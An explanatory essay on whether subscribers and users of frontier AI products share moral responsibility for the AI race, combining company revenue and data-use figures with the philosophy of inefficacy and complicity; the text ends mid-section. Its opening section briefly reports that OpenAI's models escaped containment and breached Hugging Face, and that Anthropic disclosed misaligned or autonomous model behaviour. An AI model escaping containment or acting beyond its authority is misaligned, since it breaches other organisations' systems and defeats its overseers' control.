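# Do people who use frontier AI products share responsibility for the AI race?

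## What a user gives to an AI company, and what is meant by the race

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These companies compete to build more capable systems sooner, and so do states. Critics call this competition the race and object that it rewards taking risks. Some also hold that people who pay for the companies' products, or merely use them, share responsibility for the race. Philosophers have long argued over similar claims about people who buy meat or cheap clothing. The new questions in the case of AI are mostly factual. They concern what harm the race is supposed to cause and what users give companies that could help cause it.

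### The race and the harms feared from it

The feared harms range from computer crime to human extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI was still under scrutiny for it in December, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers. The first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors is that the company's models have behaved, and may again behave, in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

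Anthropic's warning is relevant to users because Anthropic itself published it, so the danger isn't hidden from its customers. The warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus for fear of lawsuits.

Competition makes such harms more likely, even if no company is reckless or dishonest. Suppose a company has finished a model and believes that three more months of testing would uncover serious faults. It would lose customers by waiting and bear that loss alone, while everybody, including its rivals, would benefit from a safer release. If it also expects a rival to release a similar model in the meantime, the delay may not even make people safer. So the company has a reason to test less than it would if it had no competitors. The same reasoning applies to spending on security and to deciding whether to train a more dangerous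 model at all.

Anthropic's disclosures to investors show some sign of this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also concludes that its business plan centres on getting AI to do the research that produces better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is one commentator's reading, and there is evidence on the other side. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its shareholders' profits against a public purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)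 gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Competition evidently leaves the companies some room to hold back. The boycott campaigners of late 2026 had to face the question of whether the race is wrong all the same.

### Revenue, and the capital that follows it

The most obvious thing a user gives is money. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month comes to $240 a year. Mint reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told his staff in a memo of 3 December 2026 that revenue "helps pay for the research and compute" (processing power) that make new capabilities cheaper and more widely available. Anthropic also plans to reinvest its revenue in research, talent and computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

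Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. So part of what a Claude subscriber pays goes to Google, which trains a competing model. Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

Revenue also helps a company attract capital. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on press accounts of an investor presentation. Investors have to cover a loss of that size, and they judge a company partly by its sales.

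A rough calculation shows how much new capital a subscription might help a company raise. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Its revenue is about $50 billion a year, so the valuation is 25 times revenue. If investors kept to that ratio, a subscription that brings in $240 a year would support $6,000 of valuation. But OpenAI is selling only about 1.6 percent of itself, so the subscription would bring in about $96 of new capital on top of the $240. Investors don't actually use a fixed ratio, since they are paying for expected growth, and a larger sale of shares would raise more. Still, the estimate suggests that the multiplier is smaller than a trillion-dollar valuation makes it sound.

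The events of autumn 2026 fit the idea that capital follows revenue. Anthropic, with about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, raised $81 billion in its share sale in November. OpenAI missed its internal revenue target and had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American press reports. But the two companies differ in many ways besides their sales, so comparing them cannot establish that capital follows revenue. Whether a little more money would change what a company does is a separate question, which users began to argue about in 2023.

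### How large the sums are

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company filed them with the US securities regulator. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly, and its figures come from executives' remarks and leaks. They are usually for "annualized" revenue, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

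In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, correcting an earlier press figure of $70 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the same figure for the end of September, Mint reported. Two later figures are unconfirmed. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and NTV relayed a press report that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 as a whole.

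ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. About 100 million customers pay, or 8.5 percent of the weekly total, according to an investor presentation that PYMNTS describes. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that number.

The share of revenue that comes from individuals is less clear. At the start of 2026, consumers brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue and business customers 40 percent. By August, business customers were bringing in more than consumers, Friar told shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese digest of a CNBC report. Individual subscriptions must therefore make up less than half of OpenAI's revenue, but the exact share is unconfirmed. The share is smaller still at Anthropic, where an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put business customers at roughly 80 percent of revenue, an estimate made before the company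 published its accounts.

One subscriber's payments are a tiny share of these sums. At OpenAI's third-quarter pace of $40 billion a year, $240 would be six billionths of its annual revenue. At $50 billion a year, it would be a little under five billionths, or what the company takes in every 0.15 seconds. But subscribers' combined payments are large. A hundred million people paying $240 each would bring in $24 billion a year, close to half of $50 billion, though some subscribers pay less than that and some a good deal more.

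### Conversations as training data

Users also supply text. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues studied the consumer terms of six services as of November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat, and DeepSeek. Two annotators answered the same 59 questions about each set of terms, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements.

Under the terms of five of the six services, the provider trains its models on users' prompts and the model's answers unless the user opts out. Google's terms for Gemini did not mention training, but Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research that found both the practice and the opt-out in Google's privacy policy. The default is the same for paying users. Even if users opt out, Anthropic may train on a conversation in which they rate an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The study excluded business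 accounts, so its findings do not apply to people who use a chatbot through an employer.

Permission to train on a conversation does not show how much that conversation improves a model. One person's chats are a tiny part of what 1.2 billion weekly users type, and many of those chats probably do nothing to improve a model. Corrections and ratings may help more. According to The Tribune, Anthropic lists customer feedback among the ways it plans to improve its models.

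Indirect evidence also suggests that chatbot text has a market price. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. But Claude wrote that text, and ordinary users' words may be worth much less.

Whatever its value, this is the easiest contribution to withdraw. Money is harder to withhold, but a user who changes the setting and doesn't use the rating buttons still has the whole product.

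### What free users give, and what they cost

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. They give OpenAI their conversations and see advertisements, and some subscribe later. They also add to the user count, which has long been a selling point with investors.

That last contribution now matters somewhat less than it did. Constantin reported that Brockman's December memo demoted weekly users to one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". In an example quoted by Mint, Brockman said that if the same spending would win more weekly users in one region but more future revenue in another, OpenAI should prefer the revenue. The company still wants more users, but chiefly for the revenue they may bring in later.

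ChatGPT already earns advertising revenue. According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, Friar put it at $3 billion a year but warned against making much of the figure, because OpenAI had extrapolated it from Cyber Monday alone, when American retailers advertise heavily. At face value, that is $2.50 a year for each weekly user, about a hundredth of what a subscriber pays.

But answering free users' questions also costs OpenAI money, and the quarterly figures give a crude upper limit on how much. Revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion. If OpenAI had spent all of that on its roughly 1.1 billion free users, each would have cost about $19 for the quarter. The true amount must be far lower, since that total also covered research, staff and service to paying customers. But it could easily exceed the 60 cents per user that advertising brings in each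 quarter.

The balance looks worse for Anthropic. Rijo reported that the company has no plan to sell advertisements, and its customers want more computing than it can supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. A free Claude user takes up capacity that a paying customer might have used. Free use does not necessarily hold Anthropic back, since the company chooses to offer it, presumably because enough free users later pay or recommend the product at work. Still, the case that a free user contributes to the race is much weaker than the case that a subscriber does, and it rests mostly on data and possible future revenue.

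### Seats bought by employers

A growing part of the money comes from employers, who buy accounts ("seats") for their staff or pay according to use. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who does not write code with Claude, according to an Anthropic filing summarised in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, an upper limit nearly four times the price of an ordinary subscription.

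Usage-based payments make up the "substantial majority" of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers who pay this way owe more with every task an employee gives Claude. According to the retention figure that The Indian Express explains, a group of customers that together spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900.

The spending is also concentrated. Five customers provided about $8.3 billion, or about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Matching that over the same period would take about 46 million people paying $20 a month. Many business customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch noted, so a few purchasing departments have leverage over the company that no individual subscriber has. The employees who use the products may have had no say in the purchase, so their position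 needs separate treatment.

### The argument and its terms

Responsibility comes up in the ethics of AI mostly in another connection. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, an overview written for an encyclopedia, discusses it as a matter of who should answer for the results when people use these systems, and expressly leaves existential risk aside. The argument about the race concerns what use does for the company, whatever the user does with the answers. It has four premises and a conclusion:

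1. The race is wrong: the companies that run it expose everyone to grave dangers without sufficient justification.
2. People who use the companies' products contribute to the race.
3. These users know that they contribute, or should know it.
4. They could refrain at a reasonable cost to themselves.
5. Therefore they share responsibility for the race.

The conclusion does not follow without the further principle that anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong, and could reasonably have refrained, shares responsibility for it. Stated this broadly, the principle covers too many people. A café owner who sells lunch to OpenAI's engineers also knowingly helps the company in a small way and could turn them away, but few people would call the owner responsible for the race. A defender of the argument has to explain why a subscriber is different, perhaps because the subscriber pays for what the companies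 are racing to improve.

The premise about knowledge is also weaker than it looks. Everybody knows that a subscription gives a company money, but fewer people know that their conversations may train its models. Pandit and colleagues cite extensive research showing that consumers do not read the terms they accept. Fewer still will have looked for warnings of catastrophe in a prospectus of nearly 440 pages. So for many users the premise holds only if they "should know" these things, which depends on how much a person ought to find out before paying $20. Users also differ in how much they would lose by refraining. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays would lose little, while a blind person who relies on one to describe photographs would lose a lot.

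People often don't distinguish between causing, contributing and being complicit. To *cause* an outcome, in the plainest sense, is to do something without which it would not have happened. No single subscriber causes the race in this sense, because it would go on without her. To *contribute* is to add to a company's resources, through money, data or visible demand. She does that even if the company would have done exactly the same without her $240. To be *complicit* is to bear responsibility for a wrong that others commit, because one helped or took part. The example of the café owner suggests that contributing is not enough for complicity, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes.

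Finally, to be *blameworthy* is to deserve reproach, which depends partly on whether the person has an excuse. An employee who would lose her job if she refused to use Claude may be complicit but not blameworthy. Conversely, if a man tries to subscribe because he wants the race to go faster but his bank declines the payment, he has contributed nothing, though his critics could still reproach him for trying.

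## Whether one purchase can make a difference: the debate from 1975 to 2020

If one subscriber cancels, OpenAI loses $240 a year and the race presumably goes on as before, so it is hard to see how the effects of her subscription could make it wrong. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection and have debated it for half a century, usually with the example of buying chicken. The objection is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act only by its consequences. If no single purchase has bad consequences, they apparently cannot object to any purchase, even when all the purchases together do great harm. Other moral theories face the objection too, because almost all of them treat harm to others as a reason against an act.

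### Glover's bandits and the weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the problem its modern form in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl. A week later the bandits want to do it again but have begun to feel scruples. One of them finds a solution. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their entire lunch again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Glover writes in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

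Glover answers with a "principle of divisibility". Where harm is a matter of degree, an act with an unnoticeable effect still counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

He did not extend the principle to all-or-nothing outcomes. In an election, a candidate who leads by one vote wins outright, so a vote that does not tip the result has no effect on who governs. A voter who knew how everyone else would vote would usually have no reason to vote, apart from side effects. Using an electric heater during a power shortage is more like stealing beans, because it might prolong the cuts for everybody by a hundredth of a second. Much of the later debate is about whether buying a product is more like voting or stealing beans.

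Glover also considered the excuse "if I don't, someone else will". In his example, a scientist who thinks chemical weapons research should stop accepts a job in it because an equally able candidate would otherwise take the post. Glover pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, so the excuse would cover those jobs too. Yet he did not think the excuse was easy to refute. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute it if the act is fully described. If every scientist took such a job only when an equally able candidate would otherwise take it, the outcome would be the same as if they had all refused.

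Glover preferred to look at side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the rival candidate might not bother to do. His refusal may influence colleagues, and a life of working half-heartedly on something he despises may corrupt him. Glover gave special attention to "spirals", in which each person's conduct affects what others do next. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. But he admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still be right to take the job. He was also unimpressed by the reply that one should at least keep one's own hands clean, because doing so may harm other people.

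### Parfit on shares, sets and small chances

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discussed Glover's cases and identified five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of the group's effect. Suppose five people save 25 lives together when four would have been enough. If each has saved five lives, then each does better to join the group than to save one other person who will otherwise die. That is absurd, because the fifth helper adds nothing. It would be the same mistake to divide the harm of the AI race by the number of subscribers and hold each responsible for an equal share. Glover's own fractions come close to this, so it matters that he applied them only to harms of degree.

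Parfit also argued that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Both still act wrongly, because together they kill him. To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not part of the smallest group because it would have been enough for the gunmen to act differently.

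This test is hard to apply to subscribers. Suppose a company would stop racing if 60 million of its 100 million subscribers left. Many different groups of 60 million could make it stop, and each subscriber belongs to some of these groups but not others. Parfit saw that he needed a further rule for such cases. Later philosophers tried to explain what makes someone a participant in a wrong, whether or not her actions make a difference.

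Parfit's remarks on small chances had more influence on the debate about shopping. In his example, a vote in a close American state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. Multiplying the total benefit by the chance gives an expected benefit of twice the average benefit per American. A citizen who cares about others therefore has a reason to vote if twice that average benefit outweighs the trouble of voting. Parfit added that nobody would want nuclear engineers to ignore one-in-a-million risks, because each reactor has many parts and runs every day.

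Parfit's best-known case concerns effects too small to feel. A thousand torturers each used to torment one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" were as wicked as ever. The case matters less for AI than his point about chances, because imperceptible discomfort is not what people fear from the race.

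### Kagan's threshold argument

Peter Singer had applied the reasoning about chances to meat in 1980, and Alastair Norcross did so again in 2004. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives the most careful version. In its example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. He doesn't notice single sales, but whenever about 25 chickens have been sold, he orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. She doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because a crate twice as large would halve her chance and double the effect.

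An AI company might add computing capacity in the same way, one block for every 100,000 subscribers. Suppose each block draws 10 megawatts of electricity. With 12 million subscribers, the company runs 120 blocks, which draw 1,200 megawatts, or an average of 100 watts per subscriber. One more subscriber triggers a new block only if the number of other subscribers is one short of a multiple of 100,000. If, as far as she knows, that number is equally likely to be any distance from the next multiple, her chance of triggering a block is 1 in 100,000. Her expected effect is therefore 10 megawatts times that chance, or 100 watts, which equals the average.

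Kagan shows that a purchase makes a difference only when the total number of purchases lands exactly on a threshold. If exactly 50 people buy chickens in a day, every one of them makes a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would have ordered only one crate instead of two. If 67 people buy, not even the 50th buyer makes a difference, because without her the next customer would have been the 50th and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. So a subscriber should ask how likely it is that the company's total will land exactly on a threshold.

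The arithmetic works because of an identity that Allan Gibbard used in 1971. Let F(k) be the capacity a company runs when it has k subscribers. The difference between having n subscribers and having none is the sum of n steps, from F(0) to F(1), from F(1) to F(2), and so on. The average step is therefore the total effect divided by n. The expected effect of one more subscriber is an average of such steps too, but weighted by the probability p(k) that exactly k other people subscribe:

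expected effect = p(0)[F(1) − F(0)] + p(1)[F(2) − F(1)] + p(2)[F(3) − F(2)] + …

The weighted average is close to the plain average if the probability is spread fairly evenly over a range with a typical number of thresholds. It can be far smaller if the only large steps are where p(k) is almost zero.

Kagan's conclusion therefore depends on three conditions. First, the seller has to respond to the number of customers, and in proportion. If the AI company built only half a block at each threshold, the expected effect would be 50 watts. Second, other customers must not change their behaviour because of this one, for instance by signing up when she leaves. Third, the buyer must not know how close the total is to a threshold. Kagan acknowledges this last condition. He imagines a telephone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens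 that day. The 67th buyer then knows that her purchase is harmless, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist cannot object to it.

He also stipulates that the chicken suffers more than the diner enjoys eating it. If n buyers together cause a total harm of B and gain a total benefit of g, each causes an expected harm of B/n and gains g/n, so buying is bad when B is greater than g. With chatbots, whether B is greater than g is disputed, because users gain a good deal and nobody can measure the harm of the race.

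Kagan went further and claimed that every such case has thresholds somewhere, even that of the harmless torturers. He imagined asking a victim whether he is in pain with none of a thousand switches on, then with one on, then two, and so on. The victim says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so his answer must change at some point, even if only from a firm "no" to a hesitant one. Kagan concluded that the switch flipped at that point changed how the victim feels. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this does not follow, because "in pain" has no sharp boundary and the victim's answer may change without any one switch having made him feel worse. Thresholds are easy to find for chickens and computers, though, and the difficulty there is how often one buyer reaches them.

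### Budolfson's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued against the threshold argument with a story about Richard, who prints paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. Anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that each purchase has a much smaller chance of adding 5,000 shirts than the 1 in 5,000 one might expect from Kagan's reasoning.

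How much smaller depends on how sales vary. If they follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying one is then about a sixteen-millionth of a shirt. That figure is too precise to trust, because real sales sometimes jump for reasons the bell curve doesn't account for. If there is a 1 percent chance that the shirts become fashionable, and every sales total between 16,000 and 26,000 is then equally likely, the chance of hitting the threshold rises to one in a million. The expected effect rises to a two-hundredth of a shirt, about 80,000 times the first estimate. Anyone who claims that a purchase has virtually no expected effect is therefore also claiming to know the probabilities of unlikely sales totals very accurately.

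Budolfson believes that real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Shops and wholesalers throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. He says the slack needs to be reliable, but not large. Even if one purchase moved the price of cattle by a cent, it probably wouldn't change how many animals American ranchers raise, because they decide that mainly by their land, their budget and the cost of feed. Those who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow.

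His other example, household electricity, is less convincing. He argues that switching off the lights has virtually no expected effect on how much power a region produces, because the change is too small for the producers to measure. But a power grid stores very little energy, so its generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When the lights go off, the system burns slightly less fuel on average, whether or not an instrument registers the change.

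Budolfson's criticism also bears on complicity. If buying a chicken brings the farm no extra revenue, the buyer hasn't benefited the farm, and it is harder to say that she has supported it.

### Answers from economists and philosophers

Agricultural economists usually estimate the effect of a purchase from market data. An extra purchase pushes the price up slightly, so some other buyers buy less and output rises by less than the amount bought. If a price rise of 1 percent leads producers to supply s percent more and buyers to demand d percent less, buying one more unit raises output by s/(s + d) units. With s at 3 and d at 1, that is three quarters of a unit. F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011) that a consumer who gives up a pound of chicken reduces production by roughly three quarters of a pound.

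This does not quite answer Budolfson. He accepts that large changes in demand affect production, but denies that one shopper's share of the response can be inferred from s and d, which economists estimate from changes in price and quantity involving thousands of tons. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019), the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman defended the inference from the market to the individual. They argued that companies in competitive, low-margin industries have good reason to limit waste and follow demand closely, so slack does not reduce the expected effect of a purchase to nearly nothing.

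A footnote to the T-shirt story supports them. In it, Budolfson stipulates that unsold shirts fall apart after a month. If the shirts lasted, each sale would leave Richard with one fewer for the following month and bring his next print run a little nearer. Carrying stock over delays the effect of a purchase but doesn't cancel it. The effect is cancelled only when unsold stock is thrown away. Meat does spoil, so the facts about each industry matter.

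Philosophers remained divided. Norcross (2020) argued that the objections to his and Kagan's calculations fail. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, called the threshold argument the most promising reply open to consequentialists but judged it inadequate.

The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that slack that stops one person's purchase from making a difference may do the same to a small group's. If a shirt maker usually sells 15,000 shirts, even 1,000 extra customers acting together would not change his print run. The inefficacy objection was supposed to reveal a conflict between what each person has reason to do and what they all have reason to do together. Where slack is large, that conflict disappears, because neither one customer nor a thousand has much reason to change what they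 buy. This makes the objection less paradoxical, but it also suggests that small boycotts may not work.

### One person's emissions

Greenhouse gas emissions differ from meat purchases because there is no butcher to change an order in response to them. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday afternoon, just for fun. He examined a series of moral principles and found none that clearly forbids it. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. He compared it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of torrential rain, which would not cause the flood. He thought that governments had to solve the problem and that citizens should press them to do so.

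John Broome, a British philosopher who trained as an economist, took the opposite view in *Climate Matters* (2012). He estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, destroy more than six months of healthy human life. At that rate, a drive that emits 10 kilograms destroys a little over three minutes of healthy life, whether one person loses it all or many people lose a little each. This figure comes from dividing a total, so it is open to Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that one drive need not do its proportional share of the harm. Broome answered in *Against Denialism* (2019) by appealing to expected harm. He argued that the weather is so unstable that even a small emission will eventually change storms and droughts, some for the worse and some for the better, and that more gas makes the worse outcomes more likely on balance.

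Broome's argument is more convincing, at least about expected harm. Nobody knows where the climate's thresholds lie, no one periodically discards surplus carbon dioxide, and other drivers do not emit more when one person stays home. Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had argued in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) that dangerous warming emerges only at a large scale, so a single drive contributes no harm of its own. But such harm must still depend on the amount of greenhouse gas, which is all Broome's argument requires.

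Garvey's *Climate Change and Causal Inefficacy* lists flying on holiday and heating empty rooms among a person's environmentally unfriendly choices, but the two affect emissions differently. A gas boiler burns more fuel as soon as someone turns it up, whereas an airliner usually takes off even if one more seat is empty. *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, therefore compares buying a seat on a transatlantic flight to buying a chicken, since each purchase has a small chance of changing what a company does. Using AI has both kinds of effect. A data centre uses electricity each time it answers a question, while a company's decision to train a new model is more like an airline's decision to add a flight.

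### Helping without making a difference

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky rejected an assumption both sides had shared, that an act can help to bring about an outcome only if the outcome might have been different without it. Parfit had described a thousand thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for them. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to feel. Nefsky holds that a person who adds a pint helps to relieve the men's thirst even if no man would feel thirstier without it. On her account, the pint helps if it is still possible at the time that the men will stay thirsty partly because too few people give water. Once the cart is certain to hold enough, another pint is superfluous.

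The same idea applies to helping to do harm. A subscription would help the race along if the race might still slow down partly because too few people subscribe. If investors were certain to make up any shortfall, the subscription would be superfluous. Nefsky's condition is therefore weaker than Kagan's, which requires a chance that this particular subscription will change the outcome. But her account leaves unclear how much such help should count, whereas expected effects at least have a size. If a subscription changes nothing and its owner uses it to run a small business, it is hard to say why the fact that it helped should lead her to give it up.

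Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), found other gaps in Kagan's theory. He argued that some cases with thresholds involve infinities, and that expected values cannot settle them. He also argued that some collective harms have no thresholds because outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, but they are not equally good, and slightly improving one would not make it better than the other.

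The objection about infinities is unlikely to apply to a subscriber's choice, but the one about parity might. Suppose data centres are added one at a time, and each makes useful services a little cheaper and a disaster a little more likely. Perhaps no single addition makes the world worse, because the gain and the risk are too different to compare precisely, but a hundred additions clearly do. Then no purchase can trigger a harmful step, and Kagan's argument has no harms to add up. Someone who thinks the race threatens human extinction will probably reject this description, because she will think each increase in risk makes the world worse. The description better fits the view of someone who thinks the benefits and dangers of AI are closely matched.

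### A product without crates

ChatGPT subscribers' payments reach OpenAI without passing through a wholesaler who could absorb them, and OpenAI can count its subscribers exactly. Budolfson's doubt about whether a farm receives any extra revenue when someone buys a chicken therefore doesn't apply to these subscriptions. His argument that buyers do not even benefit the producer also fails for AI companies, except that a very heavy user can cost more to serve than she pays.

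However, an AI company can sell the same model to another million people without training a new one, whereas a butcher who sells 25 chickens has to order 25 more. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) makes this point about universities that consider restricting students' use of AI for the sake of the climate. Companies build general models for everyone, so a restriction at one university would not necessarily reduce how often they train. That is true, but it leaves room for a small chance of a large effect, which is all that Kagan's argument requires. The worked example about computing capacity also needs correcting, because more subscribers require more computers to answer their questions, and only some of that capacity would ever go to training more powerful models. For a time, heavy use may compete with training for the same machines.

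A subscription can therefore speed up the race mainly by adding to the company's budget. It does so only if the company faces what economists call a funding constraint, meaning that it would do more if it had more money. Suppose that it does, and that it approves another $1 billion of spending for every extra $1 billion of revenue. A subscriber who pays $240 then has about a 1 in 4 million chance of triggering an approval, so the expected effect of her subscription is $240 of extra spending. Whether that estimate is justified depends on how predictable the company's revenue is. Richard sells about the same number of shirts every month, but Anthropic took in more during the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year. When sales are this hard to predict, it is reasonable to spread the probability over a wide range of totals, as Kagan does, and rash to claim to know that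 no threshold is near.

Slack is the more serious problem. Anthropic had plenty of cash after its share sale in November 2026. If it covers a revenue shortfall from that cash and spends as planned, losing one subscriber, or even ten thousand, changes nothing for the time being. But unlike Richard's paper shirts, cash carries over from one year to the next. A dollar lost this year leaves the company a dollar poorer when it plans the next, so this slack mostly postpones the effect. OpenAI, which was struggling to raise the capital it wanted, had less slack. The expected effect of a subscription on spending is probably close to the average effect for a company that is short of money, and much smaller for one that has more than it can usefully spend.

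How much *harm* that spending does is a separate question, and since 2023 some users have tried to put a price on that harm. The danger may not grow in proportion to a company's budget. If it depends mainly on how soon the leading company reaches some level of capability, money for a company that is far behind may add little danger, or may add a great deal by frightening the leader into going faster. A company might also spend an extra million on security. Kagan's butcher always orders the same kind of chicken, but an extra dollar at an AI company could make the race more or less dangerous.

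In one case, a subscriber can truthfully say that someone else will pay if she doesn't. When a company has too little computing power for all the customers who want it, each one who leaves makes room for another, and revenue stays about the same. Anthropic's customers were in roughly this position in 2026. The excuse holds only while the shortage lasts, because a company that sees less demand has less reason to order more machines.

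AI companies reason about themselves in a similar way. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic defends its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. Unlike Glover's scientist, who claimed that his replacement would do the same work as he would, Anthropic claims that its replacement would do the work worse, and so that the company *does* make a difference, for the better.

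Glover's questions about the scientist also apply to Anthropic's defence, which depends on what rivals would do without the company, what else its staff could achieve, and whom its refusal would influence. Glover excused his scientist partly because nobody would notice an obscure man's refusal, but he remarked that it would have been different for someone like Bertrand Russell, and a leading AI company is closer to Russell's position. Anthropic's presence may also push rivals to move faster, in which case the AI development it says will happen "regardless" is partly its own doing. A customer who pays for Claude because she accepts Anthropic's defence can't also use the inefficacy objection, because her reason for paying assumes that subscriptions together help a careful company stay in front, and they would help a careless company in the same way.

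## Whether taking part is wrong even when it changes nothing: theories of complicity since 2000

Even if one subscription makes no difference to the race, not even a small expected one, paying for it might still be wrong, because people sometimes seem to do wrong just by taking part. A man who joins a lynch mob of two hundred does wrong even if the other 199 would have killed the victim without him. Since 2000, philosophers have tried to explain what counts as taking part and when it makes someone responsible for what others do. Customers are a hard case because they don't belong to the group running the race but aren't quite bystanders either.

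### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In *Complicity* (2000), the American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the Allied air raids on Dresden in February 1945 as his main example. More than a thousand bombers started a firestorm that destroyed the city centre. Philosophers usually cite 35,000 deaths, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died. The fire was already out of control when many of the crews arrived, and the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, each airman can argue that he made none, and hardly anyone is responsible for the deaths.

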